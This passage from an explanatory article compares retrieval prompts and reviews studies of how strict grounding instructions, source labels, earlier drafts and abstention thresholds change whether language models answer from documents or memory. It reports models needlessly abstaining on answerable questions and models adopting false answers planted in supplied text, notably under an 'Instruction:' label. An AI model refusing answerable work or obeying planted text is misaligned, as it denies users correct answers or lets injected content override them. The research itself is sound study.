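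| Neo4j, authoritative answers | Never doubt it | No context supplied | Forbidden for corrections |

None of these prompts explicitly lets the model fall back on its own knowledge, and the advice from Anthropic and Google described earlier also rules this out. Only OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1 includes a prompt that permits it, alongside a strict one.

Such prompts suit questions about a company's own data, as in OpenAI's NewTelco example. But when a developer copies them into a system for general questions, they can keep the model from giving answers it could otherwise give. We can't judge from these pages how common this problem is, because they don't include the number of working systems that use such prompts unchanged.

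### One strict prompt, thirteen models

The effect of a published prompt also depends on how closely the model follows it. In 2024, many small models hardly followed such instructions. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, told models to reply "unanswerable" when the retrieved passages lacked the answer. When none of the five passages for a question from the Natural Questions dataset contained the answer, Llama 2 7B gave that reply only 2.8% of the time, compared with 44.1% for GPT-4o mini and 52.4% for Gemma 7B. But Gemma gave the same reply to 28.6% of the questions whose passages did contain the answer, compared with 0.7% for Llama 2.

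Ignoring the instruction rarely produced a correct answer in these tests. GPT-4o mini attempted 55.9% of the uncovered questions but correctly answered only 2.0% of all uncovered questions, so fewer than one in 25 of its attempts was right. On TriviaQA, about one in eight attempts was right. The prompt discouraged answering from memory, so these rates may understate what the model knew.

Newer models follow a strict prompt more closely, though to varying degrees. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, gave 13 models 600 questions from business customers, each with retrieved text. All three work at Yellow.ai, which makes chatbots for companies. The prompt told the model to use only "information from the knowledge snippets" and, if they lacked the answer, to give a standard apology instead of using outside knowledge. It also assigned the model one of five roles, such as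 an IT support agent, with rules about tone, length and format.

The table shows seven of the models. An "unsupported" reply contains information that the snippets don't support.

| Model | Rule violations | Correct | Unsupported | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 660 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 86% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 87% | 7% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 812 | 78% | 5% | 16% |
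| DeepSeek R1 | 1,061 | 83% | 9% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 1,094 | 82% | 3% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 76% | 8% | 16% |

The number of violations is a poor measure of whether a model stayed within the documents, because it also includes replies that ran too long, lacked an empathetic opening or weren't in HTML. The grading prompt for violations includes the instructions, the question and the reply, but not the snippets, so the grader could not have checked whether a reply matched the snippets. Claude Sonnet 4 did the grading and may have favored its own replies.

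The "unsupported" column is more useful because a separate grading prompt compared each reply with the retrieved text. By this measure, DeepSeek R1 went beyond that text three times as often as GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so no more often than GPT-5, despite 434 more rule violations, so a model that often breaks format rules can still keep to its sources.

Abstention rates varied just as much, from 5% to 16%. Tripathi and colleagues found that o4-mini, which had a high rate, declined many questions it could easily have answered from the snippets. The ban on outside knowledge can't fully explain those abstentions, since the model didn't need outside knowledge to answer. For the other models, we can't separate needless abstentions from proper ones, because the results don't show how often each model abstained when the snippets contained the answer.

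The study shows that a developer who switches models without changing the prompt may get three times as many abstentions. It can't show how many known answers the prompt suppressed, because it had no closed-book test.

### Scores that count memory as an error

Tripathi and colleagues' grader labels anything in a reply that is not in the snippets as hallucination, even if it is true. Joren and colleagues' grader compares the reply with the reference answer and accepts a true answer from any source. A correct reply from memory can therefore count as an error in the first study and a success in the second.

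Splunk's guide for developers, *Preventing Out of Context Information*, recommends explicitly telling the model to use only the provided context. In its example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the system retrieves a passage that gives the tower's location and designer but no date. The model correctly answers 1889, but the guide treats this as the fault to prevent because the passage doesn't contain the date. Splunk says the constrained reply adheres better to the context "even though it provides less information".

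As with Setiawan's benchmark, a developer who chooses a prompt by its grounding score will tend to pick one that suppresses correct answers from the model's memory.

Some systems now apply the stricter standard while they are running. By November 29, 2026, LangChain had rebuilt its tutorial around agents and listed "rubric-checked grounding" as one option. A second model checks whether the retrieved text supports the draft answer, and the first model revises the draft until it passes or a limit on attempts is reached. This check could remove "1889" from the answer even if the original prompt let the model use what it knew.

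## Experiments that reword the prompt

Most published retrieval prompts encourage a model to rely on the documents it is given. Researchers first wrote these prompts because older models often answered from memory even when a passage contradicted them. In later experiments, researchers loosened the instruction, named a preferred source, or added the model's own earlier answer to the prompt.

### Early prompts that favored the document

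Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on Natural Questions items that it could answer from memory. They replaced the answer in each passage with a false one. In one passage, for example, "Bosco" took Lady Gaga's place as the singer at a Super Bowl halftime show. Their memorization ratio is

*M* = *p*<sub>o</sub> / (*p*<sub>o</sub> + *p*<sub>s</sub>),

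where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of replies with the original answer and *p*<sub>s</sub> is the share with the substituted one. A model that always follows the passage scores 0.

The researchers tried several wordings, each with no worked examples, with examples whose passages were true, and with examples whose passages were false.

| Wording | No examples | True examples | False examples |
|---|---|---|---|
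| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Adds "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Adds an instruction to read the passage | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Presents the passage as Bob's words and asks for Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Combines Bob's opinion with the instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

The paper's main result, a fall in the ratio from 35.2% to 3.0%, came from using new wording and false examples together. New wording alone lowered the ratio to 9.1%, and false examples alone lowered it to 7.0%. True examples had the opposite effect, perhaps because the model could answer them without reading the passage. Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in training data.

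The prompts lowered accuracy only slightly when the passage was true. On the same questions with unaltered passages, the combined wording reduced the share of replies containing the right answer from 92.1% to 90.5%.

Zhou and colleagues also wanted models to abstain when a passage lacked the answer. In their example, a model given a passage saying that Bill Gates was born in Seattle should reply "I don't know" when asked whether he founded Microsoft. They tested this on 113 news questions with "I don't know" as one of the choices. The combined wording raised GPT-3.5's rate of correct abstention from 30.6% to 87.8%, and the model still correctly answered every question whose passage contained the answer.

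Llama 2 7B lost more accuracy from the same change. With three worked examples in the prompt, the combined wording raised its correct abstentions from 69.4% to 91.8% but lowered its accuracy on covered questions from 56.5% to 43.5%.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *How faithful are RAG models?*, tested GPT-4 with three prompts that differed in strictness. The standard prompt followed popular templates from LangChain and LlamaIndex, another toolkit for retrieval systems. The strict prompt instructed the model to follow the document literally, and the loose prompt encouraged it to weigh the document against its own knowledge. The questions covered six subjects, including drug doses and Olympic records. (The paper gives a total of 1,294 questions, but its counts by subject add up to 1,307.) The researchers altered the answer in each document by varying amounts, for instance multiplying a dose by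 anything from 0.1 to 10.

GPT-4's confidence here is the average probability of the tokens in its closed-book answer. Under the standard prompt, each 10-point rise in confidence made the model on average about 2.3 points less likely to follow the document. The effect ranged from 1.0 point for news to 4.5 points for years.

The strict prompt made GPT-4 follow the document more often at every level of confidence. The loose prompt made it follow the document much less often when it was confident, so its choice of source depended more on its confidence. A model should behave this way if its confidence predicts its accuracy well. But the paper shows this comparison only in a graph and gives no accuracy figures for the strict and loose prompts, so we can't tell how many correct documents the loose prompt led GPT-4 to reject.

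The choice of model can matter as much as the wording. In the published version of *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models the standard prompt. When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus followed the document 31% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. When only the document was right, each of the six kept its wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases.

### Stating which source to prefer

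Wu and colleagues tested the Context-Exclusive, Context-First and Memory-First instructions on two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The first two instructions tell the model to use relevant information from the documents "even if the knowledge is INCORRECT". The third tells it to use its own knowledge when it is certain. Each prompt contained at most one relevant passage, sometimes among hundreds of others.

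The reply that counts as correct depends on both the instruction and the documents:

| Documents | Context-Exclusive | Context-First | Memory-First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with memory | The shared answer | The shared answer | The shared answer |
| Contradict memory | The document's answer | The document's answer | The remembered answer |
| Irrelevant | "I don't know" | The remembered answer | The remembered answer |

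In the first row, all three instructions call for the same answer, so a difference in score is a real difference in accuracy. The loss of up to 17% under ideal retrieval mentioned earlier comes from this row. On HotpotQA, the largest drops were 12.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and 4.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Most of these losses were needless abstentions. Wu and colleagues sampled questions that a model got wrong under the Context-Exclusive instruction but right under another instruction. Depending on the model and question set, between 52% and 98% of the wrong replies were "I don't know", although the answer was in the prompt. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest percentages. But in Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice test, most of the answers lost in this situation became wrong answers, so a strict prompt can cause either needless abstentions or wrong answers.

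When the documents contradicted memory or were irrelevant, the Context-Exclusive instruction raised scores by up to 23 percentage points. Wu and colleagues conclude that restricting memory limits the best results but improves the worst ones. But the two effects are not measured on the same scale. With irrelevant documents, a model given this instruction only has to answer "I don't know", while models given the other instructions must recall the answer. With false documents, it gets credit for repeating the false claim. The gain therefore shows that the stricter instruction is easier to follow, but not that users get more true answers.

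Even that gain depended on the model family. With contradictory documents, switching to the Context-Exclusive instruction raised Qwen's score by nearly 20% but lowered Llama's by up to 10.2%. With irrelevant documents, Llama's score under this instruction fell by up to 60.1% as the number of passages grew, while Qwen's barely changed. Part of Llama's drop may come from poorer handling of long prompts, because a question counted as a success only if the model also answered it correctly when a matching document was present.

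Even when the instructions allowed models to use memory, they did not always give the remembered answer. With irrelevant documents, they often replied "no", "none" or "0". One model, given a single irrelevant passage and asked whether plants make food by "photosynthesis or moonthesis", answered "No". With 1,000 passages, it ignored the required format and explained photosynthesis correctly. The prompt demanded a number, a yes or no, or a name, with no option to decline, so the model may have answered "No" to indicate that the passage didn't help. If so, the answer format suppressed knowledge that the instructions allowed the model to use.

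### Showing a model its own draft

Another way to bring a model's memory into the prompt is to have the model answer first without documents, then include that answer alongside them. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* on 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 1,891 questions and claims with 5 to 100 retrieved documents each. Their ordinary prompt introduces the documents as text that "might be useful" and doesn't restrict the model's use of memory. The other prompt adds the model's earlier answer and a note that the model can revise it.

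They measured three kinds of steadiness:

- The no-degradation rate is how often the result with documents is at least as good as the result without them.
- Size robustness is how often adding documents leaves the result at least as good as with any smaller number.
- Order robustness is how little the result changes when the same documents appear in a different order.

All 11 models scored above 75% on each measure with the ordinary prompt. Adding the draft generally raised these scores modestly. But for every model outside the Claude family, it lowered the best accuracy the model reached at any number of documents. Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy also fell sharply, while GPT-5's stayed almost the same.

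This is probably because the model anchors on its draft, which helps it keep a correct answer when documents are distracting but also makes it keep a wrong answer when they are good. A model that always repeated its draft would score 100% on all three measures but be no more accurate than without retrieval. Cao and colleagues therefore also report a score that multiplies steadiness by accuracy.

The no-degradation rate can also stay high when a model loses answers it knew. If each answer is either right or wrong, the rate equals 1 − *a* × PSR, where *a* is closed-book accuracy and PSR is the Parametric Suppression Rate from the chemistry study. Mistral Large had a closed-book accuracy of 32.3% and a PSR of 14.1%, so its no-degradation rate would be 95.4%.

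A system can also compare the two answers outside the prompt. For each question, Wu, Wu and Zou generated one answer with the document and one without, then kept the answer with the higher probability relative to the model's usual range for that kind of answer. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on cases where either the document or the model's memory was right. Errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of cases, while errors from keeping a wrong memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The test contained far more false documents than a typical system would encounter, which favors any method that relies more on memory.

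### Labels on supplied text

A single word before a piece of text can change whether a model uses that text. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) gave four models 500 multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence stating that a particular wrong option was the answer. They changed the label before the sentence but kept the sentence itself the same. The table shows how often each model chose that wrong option.

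| Model | Accuracy without the sentence | No label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

Zhu and colleagues report that changing the label in the prompt can change how often a model adopts the false answer by 56 to 84 percentage points, depending on the model. This is the gap between the labels with the highest and lowest adoption rates for each model. The lowest was always "Example:", but the highest varied. For GPT-5.5 it was "Instruction:", followed by "Reference:" at 80.2%, 69 points above "Example:".

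For Llama 3 8B, the made-up word "Zorple:" produced the highest adoption rate of any label, 88.4%, so an authoritative meaning can't be the only reason a label raises adoption. A model could reasonably take a sentence labeled "Example:" as an illustration of how to answer rather than as a claim about the question, which may explain that label's low figures.

The effect was much smaller when the false answer appeared in a short passage that looked more like a retrieved document. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 39.4% of the time under the label "Reference:" and 23.2% under "Example:", a gap of 16 points. The gap was large again, at 71 points, when the model had to write a short answer instead of choosing a letter. On arithmetic problems, which the model could solve itself, it almost never adopted the false answer.

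The main experiment used only false statements, so low adoption always looks like an improvement. A label that makes a model ignore a false sentence would probably make it ignore a true one too, so a system that labeled its search results "Example:" might lose much of the benefit of retrieval.

### How an earlier answer is phrased

The wording of a draft also affects whether a model abstains. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected wrong closed-book answers from four open models and put each one back into the conversation in one of three ways:

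- as the model's own hedged guess ("My best guess is *c*, but I'm not sure")
- as the model's own confident statement ("The answer is *c*")
- as a user's claim ("I'm certain the answer is *c*. Please confirm it.")

These results come from the study's larger experiment, in which the researchers supplied the passages and the models had no search tool. The study also tests search agents.

When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, a confidently stated draft answer made some models abstain less. Compared with having no draft, Gemma 4 31B's abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points and gpt-oss 120B's fell by 6.7. Of the 383 questions on which Gemma had abstained without a draft, it answered 160 with the wrong draft.

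The prompt with the insisting user had the opposite effect on two models, raising abstention by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5. Gemma's rate hardly changed, and Nemotron 3 Nano almost never abstained under any wording. Pagadala and colleagues point out that this prompt changes both the speaker and the task. Saying "I can't confirm that" counts as abstaining, so the rise may come from the request for confirmation rather than from the user's pressure.

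The insisting user also lowered gpt-oss's accuracy when the passages contained the answer, from 94.9% to 82.4%. Of the 468 such questions that gpt-oss had answered correctly with no earlier answer in the conversation, it now abstained on 34, repeated the user's wrong answer on 19 and failed in other ways on 14. The wording did not restrict the model's sources or invite it to decline.

Pagadala and colleagues found that hedging a wrong draft made it less harmful. When the passages contained the answer, Nemotron repeated a confident draft 27.5% of the time and a hedged one 7.5% of the time. The other three models repeated even the confident draft in no more than 3% of cases. Cao and colleagues' prompt presents the draft without a hedge, and marking it as uncertain might preserve more of the benefit of good documents. But Pagadala and colleagues tested only wrong drafts, so they didn't measure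 how often a hedge would lead a model to abandon a correct one.

### Stated thresholds and scoring rules

A prompt can also state how sure the model must be before it answers. Moon tested whether models comply, using a variant of the scoring rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores the threshold *t*. As in the version that penalizes wrong answers, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. A compliant model should therefore abstain more as *t* rises.

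The table shows the average abstention rate for 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) when asked 500 factual questions with no documents.

| Prompt | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line changed behavior far more than the threshold did. Other wording changes also affected how often the model abstained. At a threshold of 0.75, the abstention rate was 35% with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. It was 55% when the prompt permitted abstention without giving a threshold.

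Models that followed the threshold could have produced the flat second row. If a model estimated that nearly all its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right, it should abstain on them at every threshold in the table. But this can't explain the first row, where abstention fell as the threshold rose. Some models also abstained on a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one. These reversals affected 13.5% of a model's questions on average, and up to 40%.

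Moon then ran a test in which the models didn't have to judge their own confidence. The prompt included a model's own answer and the probability that it was right, and the model had to decide whether to give that answer. If the probability was 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.46, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions still rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

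Stronger models comply better, though not fully. Moon reports that the four frontier models tested in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they scored below a model that always abstains.

Applying the threshold in software worked better in some conditions. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge whether its answer was true. Moon then converted that judgment into a probability, using questions with known answers, and showed the answer only if the probability exceeded *t*. This method showed answers to 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, it scored 0.134 points more per question than the prompt with the "I abstain" line. At 0.75, the difference was too small to be sure of.

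The method depends on calibration questions that resemble the real ones. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects, the method did worse at 0.75 than always abstaining.

Moon also trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, which it hadn't seen in training, the model answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised that to at least 93%. A developer who relies on a learned abstention rule could therefore undo it with an unrelated request about style.

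### Three versions of one system prompt

A developer choosing between memory and documents can start from one of three instructions.

**Documents only**

> Answer from the documents provided. You may draw conclusions that follow directly from them. If they do not answer the question, say so.

**Documents first, then labeled memory**

> If the documents provided answer the question, answer from them. If they do not, answer from your own knowledge and begin with "Not from the documents:". If you do not know, say so.

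**Free combination**

> Use the documents provided together with your own knowledge to give the most accurate answer you can.

The table gives the expected behavior in the four cases. "Tested" means researchers ran a prompt with a similar rule in different words.

| Case | Documents only | Documents first, then labeled memory | Free combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-Gold | Correct answer, with some needless abstention (tested) | Correct answer from the documents (tested) | Correct answer, with its source unclear (tested) |
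| Known-Noisy | Abstention (tested) | Correct answer from memory, with some failures (tested); a label on it (inferred) | Correct answer from memory, with some failures (tested) |
| Unknown-Gold | Correct answer, with some reading errors (tested) | Correct answer from the documents (inferred) | Correct answer from the documents (tested) |
| Unknown-Noisy | Abstention (tested) | Admission of ignorance or a labeled wrong guess (inferred) | Often a wrong guess (inferred) |

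The documents-only version suits questions about accounts, contracts or company policy, as in the NewTelco example. Its second sentence is meant to keep a model from declining when the answer takes one obvious step of inference, though this benefit is itself inferred. Its last sentence risks also removing answers that the documents contain, as Setiawan found with an explicit abstention rule.

The second version suits a general reference service whose searches often miss facts that the model knows. Wu and colleagues tested the fallback to memory without a label and found that it sometimes failed, so the prompt shouldn't force every reply into a name, a number or a yes or no. Neither they nor Zhu and colleagues, who studied labels on the text a model reads, tested whether models reliably label remembered answers. A model may also omit the label when it mixes search results with memory. In the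 forecasting experiments, knowledge that models never mentioned still affected their answers.

A label is worth adding if it reduces the harm of wrong answers more than it reduces the value of right ones. In the earlier worked example, the model answered the 30 uncovered questions from memory and got 18 right and 12 wrong. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 2, using memory changes the score by 18 − 24 = −6. If the label warns users well enough to halve the loss from wrong answers, the change becomes 18 − 12 = +6. But if users also get half as much value from right answers because they distrust the label, the change is 9 − 12 = −3, and abstaining is still better.

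Letting the model freely combine the supplied documents with its own knowledge suits brainstorming, early research and general questions for which a wrong answer does little harm. Canedo's permissive prompt, which took a similar approach, recovered many answers the model already knew when the supplied facts were useless. But users can't tell which parts of a reply the documents support. A developer who needs a confidence cutoff to limit wrong guesses should apply it outside the prompt.

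The four cases do not include false documents. If a document states a false answer, the first two versions tell the model to repeat it. Free combination lets the model reject that answer, and GPT-4 did so more often under Wu, Wu and Zou's loose prompt when it was confident. Other models may also need a warning that the documents may contain errors and an instruction to use memory instead. That combination worked well for three of the five models in Jeripity Venkata's test.
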